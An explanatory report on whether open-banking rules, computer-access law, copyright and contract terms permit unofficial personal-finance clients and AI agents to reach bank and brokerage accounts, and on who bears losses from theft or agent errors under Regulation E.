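Open-banking rules mostly don't protect a customer whose bank blocks their unofficial client. The rules make financial institutions share account data at the customer's request, but customers in the United States, the EU and the UK have no clear right to connect to a bank with a program of their own choosing. In the United States, a court has stopped the regulator from enforcing the main rule, which also leaves out brokerage accounts and budgeting apps. The EU and the UK have working rules, but those give access to companies that a regulator has approved.

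### What section 1033 requires

The US right comes from section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. "Subject to rules" from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a financial company must give consumers, on request, the information it holds about the products they got from it, in an electronic form they can use. The CFPB did not finish the main rule until October 2024. The CFPB's *Personal Financial Data Rights* (2024) contains the rule's text, and the agency's much longer *Required Rulemaking on Personal Financial Data Rights* (2024) gives the reasoning.

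Under the rule, banks, credit unions, card issuers and payment services such as digital wallets have to share transactions, balances, upcoming bills, the account's terms and the customer's contact details. Sharing two years of transactions is enough to comply. Institutions that hold the account also have to supply an account and routing number, or a substitute, that an app can use to set up an ACH payment. They can't charge for any of this.

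Each institution needs a consumer interface and a developer interface. The consumer interface is in practice the website or app where customers log in, and they can use it to request most of the data as a file that other software can read. The developer interface is for other companies. It has to respond properly to at least 99.5% of requests each month, and the institution can't unreasonably limit how often a company requests data.

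To use the developer interface, a company must become an "authorized third party". It gives the customer a separate document that names the bank, lists the kinds of data it wants and estimates how long it will collect them, and the customer signs. The company also has to make several promises:

- It will collect, use and keep only what it reasonably needs for the service the customer asked for. Targeted advertising, cross-selling and selling the data don't count as part of another service.
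- It will run a security program that meets federal standards for financial companies.
- It will make withdrawing permission as easy as giving it.
- It will ask for permission again after a year at most.

The rule discourages screen scraping but doesn't ban it. A bank can't meet its duty to other companies by letting them scrape, and it must not let them use a customer's password to access the developer interface. But no provision forbids a company from using that password to log in to the bank's ordinary website. The rule even lets a contractor that runs the developer interface for a bank log in as the customer to fetch the data. Akoya's proposed ban would have gone further. Still, the lack of a ban doesn't give a scraper a right to access, and a bank that detects one can usually block it.

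### Where the rule stands

Kentucky's Forcht Bank and two banking associations challenged the rule in court on October 22, 2024, the day the agency released it, according to DLA Piper's *A revamped CFPB rulemaking on personal financial data rights* (2025). The agency's new leadership then decided to rework the rule, and the court paused the case on July 29, 2025. In August the agency asked for comments on four issues: who may request data for a consumer, whether banks may charge, data security, and privacy. In late October the court barred the agency from enforcing the rule until it finishes reconsidering it.

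The largest banks had been due to comply on April 1, 2026, and smaller ones in stages until 2030. When the first date passed, no one had an enforceable duty to comply.

The agency had considered a quicker interim rule, but in January 2026 it committed to publishing a proposal and taking comments first, according to CU Times' *CFPB Shifts to Full Rulemaking for Section 1033 Rewrite* (2026). In August it sent a proposal to the White House office that reviews major regulations. Consumer Finance Monitor noted that the contents were not yet public and that such reviews usually take no more than 90 days. Those 90 days had passed by the start of December, but the agency does not appear to have published the proposal. Once it does, the public will have time to comment before the agency writes a final version, so a new rule is unlikely to bind banks until well into 2027.

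For now, the 2024 text is the best guide to what a US right to data might look like, but customers can't rely on it. Without a rule in effect, it's unclear how much the statute requires of banks. The Act also leaves enforcement to federal and state officials, so a customer whose client is blocked couldn't sue the bank under it in any case.

### Which accounts the rule covers

| Account | Does the 2024 rule cover it? | Reason |
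|---|---|---|
| Checking or savings account at a larger bank or credit union | Yes | The rule applies to those with more than $850 million in assets |
| The same account at a smaller one | No | The CFPB exempted them because of the cost; they hold about 10% of such accounts |
| Credit card from a larger bank | Yes | People use cards for everyday spending much as they use checking accounts |
| Digital wallet | Yes | This includes wallets that only pass on payments from another company's card |
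| Stocks, funds and retirement accounts | No | The CFPB declined to add them to this first rule |
| Mortgage or car loan | No | As above |
| Budgeting app such as Monarch | No | The customer got the accounts from a bank, not from the app |
| Bank account of someone living outside the US | No | The rule covers only US residents |

The rule therefore excludes nearly everything that the clients described so far give access to. It doesn't cover a Robinhood customer's stocks, options or retirement savings, although it may cover a Robinhood spending account or card. Several companies and consumer groups had asked the CFPB to add investments and retirement accounts, and some companies warned that institutions would otherwise restrict access to that data. The CFPB replied that it would deal with other products in later rules, but those seem unlikely to come soon while the first rule is blocked.

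Monarch collects data from banks for its users, so under the rule it would be a recipient of data and would have to keep the promises that an authorized third party makes to them. They could ask which data it collects and who it shares the data with. But nothing would require Monarch to give the data to another program, and it could break an unofficial client without infringing anyone's rights under section 1033. The rule doesn't cover the Israeli scrapers' users because of where they live. That leaves only clients for ordinary US bank accounts and credit cards.

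### Who may ask on a consumer's behalf

The statute defines a "consumer" as an individual or an "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for one. In law, an agent is a person or company that has agreed to act for someone else and owes them duties such as care, loyalty and confidentiality. An AI agent can't owe duties because it isn't a legal person, but the company that runs it could if it agreed to.

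The 2024 rule treated any company that completes the authorization steps as a representative. The CFPB's *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025) asked whether "representative" should cover only those with fiduciary duties, a legal obligation to put the customer's interests first.

If the CFPB adopts the narrow reading, the company behind a commercial agent would have no right to a customer's data unless it took on fiduciary duties. Customers might welcome this, because a company with a duty of loyalty would find it hard to justify recommending a savings account because the bank paid a commission. But many budgeting apps and AI companies would probably refuse such a broad obligation, and would then depend on whatever contracts the banks offered them. The CFPB asked how far the narrow reading would limit competition. It estimates that more than 100 million Americans had let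 a third party into their accounts by 2024. Most of those companies are not fiduciaries in any obvious sense.

The question matters less to someone running a client at home, who is asking for their own data and doesn't need a representative. But a bank could argue that a request doesn't really come from the customer if it's made by software that strangers wrote and an AI company's model steers. That argument would be somewhat harder for Wells Fargo to make, since its new terms let it treat requests from an AI tool as the customer's own. Those terms deal with responsibility, though, and a bank can hold customers responsible for a tool without agreeing to give the tool access.

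The same notice asked whether the rule does enough to ensure that a person has knowingly authorized a request and that the data isn't going to a criminal. An unofficial client with a copied session would provide neither assurance, because the bank would see only a valid login.

### A client on the customer's own computer

If the 2024 rule were in force, it would favor a customer of a large US bank who used an unofficial client on a laptop to fetch checking-account transactions in two ways. First, the bank would have to answer the customer's request once it knew who was asking and what they wanted. Second, the volunteer who wrote the client shouldn't need authorization, because the volunteer doesn't request or receive any data from the bank.

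However, the bank can meet its duty with a website and a downloadable file, and no provision requires it to accept requests from whatever program the customer prefers. The customer's best argument would be the rule's ban on evasion, which forbids a bank from doing anything it should know is likely to "prevent, interfere with, or materially discourage" proper access to the data. A bank that blocked all software and also made its download page nearly unusable might well violate that ban.

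A bank with a decent download page would have a strong defence. The rule allows it to refuse access, even to a consumer, when the refusal follows from reasonable security policies, concerns a specific risk the bank knows about, and applies consistently to everyone. After cases like lotusbail and Sicoob.Sdk, the bank could easily name such a risk. It would probably win, unless it blocked volunteers' clients while tolerating equally risky ones from its business partners.

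The customer can't get around this by applying to use the developer interface, because it is for third parties, and the rule defines a third party as someone other than the consumer. This is rather odd, since a company the customer has never dealt with can qualify for API access to the customer's account. A hobbyist could set up a company to apply, but the bank could turn it away unless it showed that its security was adequate and published its legal name, a website, contact details and a Legal Entity Identifier, a code that identifies organizations in financial markets.

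Someone who runs an unofficial client at home also loses most of the rule's protections, because the promises about advertising, resale and yearly renewal come from authorized third parties, and no such party is involved. When the client passes transactions to a model, the AI company receives them from the customer instead of requesting them from the bank, so the rule's limits don't seem to apply to that company either.

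### A hosted agent

A company that runs an agent on its own servers and collects data for its customers is clearly a third party. If it completes the authorization steps, the rule gives it free access to the developer interface for covered accounts. A bank could still refuse it access over a specific security risk, but would have to give the reason and keep a record.

Several of the company's promises would help someone using an AI agent. Before passing transactions to another company, such as a separate model provider, it would have to get that company to agree by contract to most of the same limits. It could use the data to improve the service the customer requested. That presumably includes correcting how the agent categorizes grocery purchases, but training a general-purpose model on people's bank records would be much harder to justify.

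The security promise also covers software. For companies that banking regulators don't supervise, the standard is the Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule, which requires procedures for assessing outside software that handles customer information. A hosted service that installed an unofficial client and its dependencies without reviewing them would break its promise to every customer, but nobody has a duty to review them in a home installation.

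The hosted agent could instead log in to the bank's website with the customer's password, which the 2024 rule discourages but doesn't prohibit. However, it would then lose its claim to access under the rule. The October blocks at JPMorgan and Schwab targeted this kind of login. It isn't clear that the rule would have stopped JPMorgan, and it doesn't cover Schwab's brokerage accounts.

The right also covers only data. The CFPB notes that its rule, unlike some foreign ones, doesn't require banks to start payments. The company behind an agent could use the account and routing numbers to arrange an ACH debit through a payment firm, but it couldn't require the bank to make a transfer on the agent's instruction.

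### An aggregator in the middle

The rule fits aggregators well when they work for another company, as Plaid does for Muse. The aggregator may handle the authorization steps, but the company that hired it remains responsible for getting the authorization right. The aggregator must promise the customer to follow most of the same limits as that company, and the document the customer signs must name the aggregator. Requiring the name is an improvement, given the confusion over Plaid's early login windows.

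The rule fits a hobbyist's setup less well. With something like Bank MCP Server, the customer runs the open-source server at home and holds the key to the aggregator. The rule defines an aggregator as a business hired by an authorized third party, but this setup has no such third party. The most sensible reading is that the aggregator would have to become the authorized third party, with all that role's duties to the customer. The customer would then have a company to complain to about the connection. The server, which a volunteer wrote, would still be outside the rule, even though every transaction passes through it.

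### Licensed companies in the EU and the UK

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), adopted in 2015, regulates two kinds of business that US law leaves largely to contract. Account information services read a customer's payment accounts at other institutions, and payment initiation services start payments from those accounts. A company must register with a national regulator to offer account information services and obtain full authorization to offer payment initiation. Both require insurance or a similar guarantee. The UK wrote the same system into its own regulations in 2017 and kept it after leaving the EU, with the Financial Conduct Authority as the regulator.

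These companies have to identify themselves to the bank whenever they connect, normally with a digital certificate. Banks can give them a separate API or let them in through the customer's own online banking. The second option still allows a form of screen scraping, but the company can't pose as the customer.

In return, a bank can't make access depend on a contract, the method JPMorgan used to get Plaid to pay. It may shut out a licensed company only for documented reasons involving unauthorized or fraudulent access, and it must report this to the regulator. This gives a licensed hosted agent a much stronger position than any currently available in the United States. An agent company without a license can work through a company that has one, much as US apps work through Plaid.

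People who read their own accounts with their own software don't need a license, because the law regulates these services only as business activities. But they normally can't get the certificate required to connect to the bank's API for licensed companies. They can still use the bank's website, subject to its terms on what may log in there. Some licensed companies let individuals connect their own accounts under the company's license. The person's own software then never handles the bank password, though it still holds a credential that gives access to the data.

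An author who only publishes the client's code isn't reading anybody's account. Running the client on a server for other people is much closer to providing an account information service, and the author may well have to register, particularly if they charge for it.

European law also limits how independently an agent can act. Customers normally have to approve each payment with two separate proofs of identity, with exceptions such as payments to payees they have marked as trusted. For access to data, an EU customer generally has to prove their identity to the bank again every 180 days. In the UK, the company accessing the data has to ask the customer every 90 days whether it may continue. An unofficial client that renews its own session can keep its access indefinitely without these checks. PSD2 covers payment accounts but, like the US rule, excludes investments, so it does little for a customer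 who wants an agent to watch a share portfolio.

The EU is replacing PSD2 with a shorter directive on licensing and a regulation that will apply directly in every member state. The European Commission proposed both in June 2023, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement in November 2025. Companies will get a transition period of more than a year after the new law enters into force, so PSD2 still applied in December 2026. Under the Commission's proposal, most banks would have to provide a dedicated API, and customers would get a dashboard for viewing and withdrawing the permissions they have given. The proposal keeps the licensing requirement and doesn't create a separate route for individuals who run their own software.

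### What a contract can still exclude

Even if customers had a working right to their data, an AI tool might not be allowed to receive it. Monarch's official connector excludes accounts linked through Finicity because the two companies haven't agreed on terms for AI access. The 2024 rule wouldn't force Finicity to agree, because the duty to share data and the ban on evasion apply to the institution that holds the customer's account. Monarch could instead request checking account data directly from the bank or hire another aggregator, but section 1033 gives it no right to data on investments at Fidelity.

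Banks would have less freedom than aggregators to exclude AI tools. A bank that excluded every AI tool in its developer interface terms would have to tie the exclusion to a specific risk and apply it evenly, which would be difficult while it promoted its own assistant. But this limit exists only in a rule that the agency can't enforce and is rewriting. For now, a US bank can put such a clause in its agreements with aggregators and a similar one in the terms customers accept when they log in.

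## Is it lawful to use or publish an unofficial client?

People who use an unofficial client on their own accounts usually break their contract with the bank, brokerage or budgeting app, but in the United States they probably don't break the law against hacking. No US court appears to have ruled on a client like those for Monarch or Robinhood, so this conclusion relies on cases about social networks, a police database and online shopping. The maintainer who publishes the client and the company that runs the agent are in different legal positions from the user, because the account isn't theirs.

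| Who | Contract | US computer-access law | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Usually in breach; this is settled where the terms ban scraping | Probably lawful while the account is open; untested for financial clients | Rarely an issue |
| Maintainer | In breach if they accepted terms that ban reverse engineering; depends on the country | Probably lawful, since publishing code isn't logging in | Lawful if they copy no company code; contested if they defeat technical protections |
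| Agent company whose software runs on the user's computer | Usually has no contract to break, but could be accused of inducing customers to break theirs | Probably lawful in the western states; untested elsewhere | Rarely an issue |
| Agent company that logs in from its own servers | As above | Contested, and risky once the institution has objected | Rarely an issue |

### What customers have agreed to

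Monarch's *Terms of Use* (effective April 2025) forbid most of what an unofficial client does. Customers may not scrape data from the service "through use of manual or automated means", store a significant part of its content, or reverse engineer it (study it to work out how it functions). A clause mostly about spam also bans processes that run while the customer isn't logged in, which might cover a nightly download.

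Some of these bans are so broad that they seem to cover ordinary use. In Monarch's terms, "content" includes the data it displays, so a customer who saves five years of transactions in a spreadsheet could be in breach. Under those terms, the restrictions apply even where Monarch itself provides a way to download something.

It is less clear whether using an unofficial client breaks the ban on sharing a password. The unofficial Monarch client moneyflow prompts for the customer's login and authenticator secret, but a customer who types them into a program on their own computer hasn't obviously shared them with anyone. Pasting them into a chat with a hosted agent is clearly sharing. The difference hardly matters for the contract, because the ban on scraping applies in both cases.

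Under its terms, Monarch can suspend or close an account for any reason, and it alone decides whether a customer has broken the rules. Closing the account may destroy the customer's records, so a household could lose years of categorized spending data over a script that did no harm. Subscription fees are generally not refundable. The terms predate Monarch's official connector, which gives customers a permitted way to connect an agent.

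Other companies have similar terms. The *Terms of Use* for PocketGuard, another budgeting app, ban automated queries and make customers responsible for anything done on their behalf. Robinhood's customer agreement has long required customers to keep their login details private and held them responsible for orders placed with them. Robinhood can also restrict trading or close an account. Either would do more harm than losing access to a budgeting app, because the customer might be unable to sell during a market fall.

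Wells Fargo can block particular AI tools under its November terms. Like most US banks, it can also close an account it no longer wants, which would interrupt the customer's wage deposits and bill payments. Whether a customer who broke the terms can still get a refund after a theft is a separate question of payments law.

US courts generally enforce terms that customers accept with a click. But to win damages, the company would have to show what the breach cost it, and one household's nightly download costs it almost nothing. Closing the account is cheaper than suing and requires no proof. In the EU and the UK, courts can refuse to enforce unfair terms under consumer law, though they might well uphold a ban on automated logins that has a real security purpose.

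A maintainer usually needs an account to watch the app's requests, and so has accepted the same terms as any other customer. A disclaimer like robinhood-mcp's may help the maintainer if a user complains about a restricted account, but it doesn't release the maintainer from those terms.

### Whose permission counts?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds the access they are authorized to have. Breaking it can be a crime, and a company can also sue if it has lost at least $5,000. The Act doesn't specify whose authorization counts when the customer agrees to a login but the company objects.

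Facebook v. Power Ventures is the most worrying case for operators of hosted agents. In 2008 Power ran a website that combined people's social networks on one page. Users gave Power their Facebook logins, and it used their accounts to promote itself to their friends. Facebook told Power to stop and blocked its IP addresses, and Power switched to new ones.

In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled against Power. Wu explains in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that the users' consent was no longer enough once Facebook had withdrawn its own. PYMNTS emphasizes that Power had evaded the blocks after receiving a letter telling it to stop. The court also said that breaking a website's terms doesn't by itself violate the CFAA. A lower court later set damages at just under $80,000.

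An agent company that logs in with customers' bank passwords after the bank has told it to stop looks a lot like Power. Someone running pyhood on a laptop doesn't, because the account is theirs and Robinhood hasn't told them individually to stay out. If Robinhood closed the account and the customer used the client to get back in, they would look more like Power.

The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in 2021, in Van Buren v. United States. A police sergeant had searched a license plate database for money, against his department's policy. The Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database and the policy limited only his reasons for using it. The Court warned that a broader reading of the law would criminalize "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity".

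This helps customers, since they are entitled to see their own balances and the terms restrict only how they do so. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people merely for breaching a website's terms. But the Court left open whether a contract can ever make access unauthorized, or whether only a technical barrier can.

Even a technical block may not settle whether access is authorized. Wu argues that blocking a piece of software doesn't withdraw the user's authorization, because the user's password still works. The argument is sensible, but Power lost to Facebook even though Facebook's blocks had also left its users' passwords working.

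hiQ v. LinkedIn, which people often cite as permission to scrape, is little help to a financial client. hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might quit, and LinkedIn told it to stop. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit found that the CFAA probably doesn't apply to pages that anyone can view without logging in, but everything a financial client retrieves is behind a login. The contract claim is more relevant, because a company can lose on it even if it hasn't violated the CFAA. A judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment in December 2022.

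A 2018 Ninth Circuit case is closer to the situation of a customer who only wants their own data. Rimini, a software support company, had used automated tools to download Oracle's support files for customers who were entitled to them, although Oracle's terms banned that method. The court held that this didn't break California's computer-access law, because Rimini had permission to take the files. By the same reasoning, a Monarch customer who uses a forbidden tool to download their own transactions isn't taking data without permission. The court was interpreting state law, though, so the case doesn't settle what the CFAA requires.

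### The agent in Amazon customers' accounts

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. On October 31, Amazon (2025) sent Perplexity a letter complaining that the company had repeatedly refused to make Comet identify itself and that its unauthorized conduct went back to at least November 2024. Amazon sued a few days later.

On March 9, 2026, a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* reports that she found strong evidence that Comet entered the accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Her finding applied the reasoning of Power Ventures to an AI agent. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit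 paused the order before it took effect. The court lifted it altogether on August 4.

The appeals court's decision depended on how Comet works. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
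3. Those servers send back an instruction, such as which button to click.
4. The assistant carries out the instruction in the user's browser.

The court concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon, because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. It ruled out the assistant because it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make customers criminals for using the assistant.

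An unofficial client used through Claude Desktop works in much the same way. With robcerda's Monarch server, Anthropic's model chooses a tool, but the request goes from the user's laptop to Monarch. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the user, rather than Anthropic, accesses Monarch.

That is good news for the AI company, but less clearly for the user. The court decided who was accessing Amazon but did not decide whether that person had authorization. Commenting on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue the users themselves. Van Buren makes a hacking claim against them unlikely to succeed. A contract claim would be easier, and the court noted that Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service.

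The decision is less reassuring for a company whose agent logs in from the company's own servers. Wu notes that many agents now run on the provider's computers, and that the court left open whether a provider's control over its agent could count as access. WSGR Data Advisor advises AI companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their tools use. Following this advice creates a security risk, because the legally safer design puts the login on the customer's computer, where any package in the same process can read it.

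Wu would judge authorization by whose purpose the software serves rather than where it runs. The AI company would normally share its user's authorization, but would lose it by using the session for a purpose of its own, such as collecting data to sell. This is a better test than the location of a server, which the user may not know. Its weakness is that the bank can't see what the user asked for. Wu replies that a court could get the evidence from the AI company. That would work in a lawsuit, but it doesn't help a bank decide whether to let a transfer through. Under Wu's test, the bank could still block the agent.

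### Where the Amazon case stands

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case went back to the lower court.

On September 21, Amazon filed a new version of its complaint, which relies more on contract than on hacking law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did. If Amazon can show that those servers did more than the judges believed, it could reopen the question of who accessed its site. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the new complaint.

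The August decision isn't final. It concerned a temporary order, and the judges limited it to the facts before them. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) says no court had decided the issue before. Federal judges outside the western states don't have to follow the decision, so a bank suing in New York could ask for a different result.

Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse on September 20, without waiting for the courts. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a notice that an unauthorized agent was violating conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Constantin reports that Amazon had asked Meta to remove it from Muse and Meta had declined. Although the notice refers to the customers' contract, Amazon seems to be targeting the AI companies. Wu found no sign in the Perplexity record that Amazon had closed the account of anyone who used the assistant.

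### What a maintainer may copy

Copyright protects the code of Monarch's app, but not the fact that a request for transactions must contain certain fields. A programmer who watches the requests leaving their own browser and writes new code to send the same ones normally copies nothing that copyright protects. Taking the phone app apart to find a hidden key is a harder case, because it involves copying the program, at least temporarily.

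US courts have allowed that kind of copying when it was the only way to make a compatible product. In Sega v. Accolade, in 1992, the Ninth Circuit held that a games company could take Sega's programs apart to learn what a cartridge needed to run on Sega's console. In 2021 the Supreme Court let Google reuse about 11,500 lines of the interface to Java, a programming language, in its Android system. Unlike Android, most unofficial clients don't need to include any code from the company whose service they connect to.

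A separate US copyright rule, in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works. It exempts people who need to study a program so that their own program can exchange information with it. This exemption fits an unofficial client fairly well, provided the programmer obtained the app lawfully. It is also unclear how far the rule protects a list of someone's grocery purchases, which is very unlikely to be a copyrighted work.

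Developers whose clients advertise ways past bot defenses are more exposed to legal claims. In 2007 Ticketmaster won a preliminary injunction against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy tickets automatically and got past CAPTCHAs. The judge thought this probably broke the ban on getting around technical locks. In McCarthy's article, Goldman adds that RMG seems to have relayed its customers' requests through its own internet addresses. Most volunteers don't do this, and only publish the code without ever seeing a user's login. But the case shows that a software maker can be liable for what its customers do with the product.

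In the United States, a contract can prohibit reverse engineering that copyright law would otherwise allow. In Davidson v. Jung (2005), a federal appeals court ruled against volunteers who had built a free alternative to Battle.net, the online service for Blizzard's games. The volunteers had clicked to accept terms that banned reverse engineering, and the court enforced those terms. It also refused them the DMCA exception, partly because their server let people play pirated copies. A budgeting client doesn't raise the piracy problem, but a maintainer who accepted Monarch's terms has agreed to a similar ban.

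EU law is much more favorable to maintainers. Under the 2009 Software Directive, anyone entitled to use a program may observe and test it to work out the ideas behind it. They may also decompile it (turn it back into readable code) if that is the only way to get the information they need to make a separate program work with it. A contract can't remove either right. The ban in Monarch's terms on trying to learn the service's "underlying ideas" would therefore be at least partly void for someone in Berlin studying their own copy of the app. But the directive doesn't cover connecting to the company's servers, so a bank could still block the finished client.

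### Stopping a project with a letter

A maintainer may have a good legal defense and still take the project down. Home Assistant, a home-automation project, has had two such disputes, one over cars and one over household appliances.

In October 2023 Mazda sent GitHub a DMCA takedown notice about a volunteer's code for connecting Mazda cars to Home Assistant. Owners used the code to lock their car doors or check their fuel from the same screen that controlled their house lights. Mazda complained that the code infringed its copyright, used proprietary information about its API and did the same things as its own app. Copyright doesn't protect what a program does, so the last complaint isn't a copyright claim. But the developer, Brandon Rothweiler, removed the code rather than risk an expensive lawsuit, and Home Assistant dropped the integration.

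Rothweiler could have sent a counter-notice, and GitHub could then have restored the code after about two weeks unless Mazda sued. But a counter-notice more or less invites a lawsuit, and a volunteer who earns nothing from the project has little reason to risk one.

In January 2024, the appliance maker Haier similarly threatened legal action against Andre Basche, a German developer, saying his Home Assistant plug-ins were causing it significant economic harm and breaking its terms. Basche said he would take them down. Other developers quickly made copies, customers complained, and within days Haier was offering to work with him. Its main concern was the cost of automated requests to its servers, which a developer can reduce by having the plug-in check appliances less often.

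Basche was ready to give in even though he lived in a country with strong rights to reverse engineer. Publicity, not a court, saved his project. A bank would probably get more sympathy than Haier did, because it could say it was protecting customers' money.

A takedown can also make users less safe, because they may go looking for another copy, as they do when a login breaks. A company that wants to protect its customers would do better to give the maintainer time to post a warning and point users to an official route.

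### How likely is any of this?

By early December 2026, no bank, brokerage or budgeting company appears to have publicly sued the maintainer of an unofficial personal-finance client or filed a takedown notice against such a client. The disputes that reached court, such as PNC's and TD's with Plaid, were between companies. A guide to Robinhood's private API has been on GitHub since 2016, so the company has had plenty of time to object.

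The absence is fairly good evidence about copyright notices, because GitHub publishes the ones it receives. It is much weaker evidence about private letters, because a maintainer who got one might delete the project, and users would see only another abandoned client.

Companies also have practical reasons not to sue the volunteers who write these clients. A lawsuit would cost far more than a volunteer could pay, annoy some of the company's keenest customers, and leave forks of the code online. A company can instead break every client at once by changing its login process. It could still decide to sue if a client became popular enough to strain its servers, or if thieves used one to rob its customers. A name or logo that looks official would also make a lawsuit more likely, since trademark claims are easier to explain to a judge than claims about an API.

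For users, the most likely consequence is a blocked login or an ended session. A closed account is much less likely. A lawsuit against an individual customer is very unlikely, and a prosecution for reading one's own transactions even more so. Companies that run agents from their own servers face the most risk because they have money, a bank can easily find them, and they can't claim they didn't know about an objection once JPMorgan or Schwab has told them to stop.

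## Who pays when money or data is lost?

US banks generally have to refund money that a thief takes with a stolen login, even if the customer was careless, but they generally don't have to refund a payment that the customer's own agent sends by mistake. Lawyers disagree about whether banks must refund a payment that an attacker tricks the agent into making. Brokerage trades follow different rules, and people who lose only data usually get no compensation.

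### What counts as an unauthorized transfer

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers most electronic payments from personal bank accounts, including debit card purchases, ACH transfers and payments through services such as Zelle. It mostly excludes wire transfers, though courts have been asked whether that exclusion applies when a thief orders the wire through online banking.

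The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* define an unauthorized transfer as one started by "a person other than the consumer without actual authority" and from which the consumer gets no benefit. Bits about Money's *One Regulation E, Two Very Different Regimes* explains that Congress expected thieves to steal cards and other means of electronic access to an account, and deliberately made financial institutions responsible for the resulting losses.

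The exception that matters most for AI agents covers transfers made by someone to whom the customer "furnished" an access device. The CFPB's text of the regulation defines an access device as "a card, code, or other means of access" that the customer can use to make transfers. A bank password fits the definition, and a session token that permits transfers probably does too. If a customer gives her brother a debit card and PIN to withdraw $100, and he takes $600, the bank owes nothing. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, makes the customer "fully liable" when someone exceeds the authority she gave them, until she tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized. The exception doesn't apply to anyone who got the card or code through fraud or robbery.

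### The deadlines for reporting a theft

Customers who report a stolen card or login within two business days of learning about the theft can lose at most $50. After that the limit rises to $500. If they still haven't reported it 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first unauthorized transfer, there is no limit on what they can lose from transfers made after those 60 days. To hold a customer responsible for more than $50, the bank has to show that prompt notice would have prevented the later transfers.

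The order of events matters more than the size of the theft, as these three versions of a $6,000 loss show. They apply the rules in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025).

| What happens | Most the customer can owe | Least the bank must refund |
|---|---|---|
| A thief takes $6,000, and the customer reports it within two business days of learning of the theft | $50 | $5,950 |
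| A thief takes $2,000. The customer finds out but waits a week to report it, and the thief takes another $4,000 on the fifth day | $500 | $5,500 |
| A thief takes $2,000, which appears on a statement sent on January 31. The customer doesn't notice until the thief takes $4,000 more in mid-April | $4,050 | $1,950 |

If the thief used no access device, for example by debiting the account with only its account and routing numbers, the $50 and $500 tiers don't apply. The customer owes nothing for transfers made before the 60 days end.

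Someone who relies on an agent to watch their spending has little reason to open their statements, so they could easily miss the 60-day deadline. A user who reads in the news that their bank client was malicious should report it immediately, because the two business days may start then, even if no money has been taken. Travel or a hospital stay can extend the deadlines.

### Why carelessness and contract terms don't raise the limits

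CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers* says that a customer who writes a PIN on the card keeps the same protection as one who memorizes it. Only late reporting raises the limits on the customer's liability. Storing a bank password in an unencrypted settings file may be foolish, but it isn't a reason for the bank to refuse a refund.

The bank also can't change the limits by contract. The Act voids any agreement that waives a customer's rights under it, and the CFPB says a bank violates the Act by trying to impose one. If a customer breaks a ban on password sharing, the bank may be able to close the account, but a thief's transfer is still unauthorized.

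This makes parts of the new bank terms look doubtful. In November 2026 Citi added a section to its online agreement about customers' responsibility for third-party AI agents. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) reports that Citi treats everything such an agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent. Citi can't enforce that if the transfer was unauthorized under Regulation E, but the terms could still discourage customers from asking for a refund or support an argument that the customer had given the agent authority.

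### One $6,000 loss, four ways

Suppose a malicious update to an unofficial bank client copies a customer's password and authenticator secret, and a thief uses them to send $6,000 out of the account. The bank has to refund the money, minus any amount it can keep under the reporting deadlines. The CFPB's guidance describes a very similar case, in which a customer shares a login with a company and a hacker steals it from the company's computers. The guidance also says that people who are tricked into revealing a login haven't furnished it, which should cover a client that was malicious from the start. The maintainer of an honest client never receives the password, which weakens any argument a bank could make that the customer furnished it to the maintainer. Courts don't have to follow the guidance, though on this point it stays close to the regulation's wording.

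In the next version there is no thief. The customer asks the agent to send a $6,000 deposit to a roofer, but the agent sends it to a former landlord on the list of saved payees. The customer almost certainly bears this loss. If the agent is a tool, the customer made the transfer. If it counts as a person, or stands in for the company that runs it, the customer would still be responsible for having given it a login, even though it exceeded its authority. A legal commentary on Mondaq likewise concludes that the law presumes such a payment is authorized, even if the agent goes beyond what the customer intended. To avoid the loss, the customer would have to argue that the agent counts as a person who made the transfer but not as a person who received the login.

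The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warns that banks may end up "underwriting the risk" of agents' mistakes. It notes that banks must also correct an "incorrect" transfer, a separate kind of error. But that category seems to fit a bank that sends the wrong amount better than one that follows its instructions exactly. The customer can ask the landlord to return the money, and the landlord has no right to keep it, but the bank may not be able to force its return.

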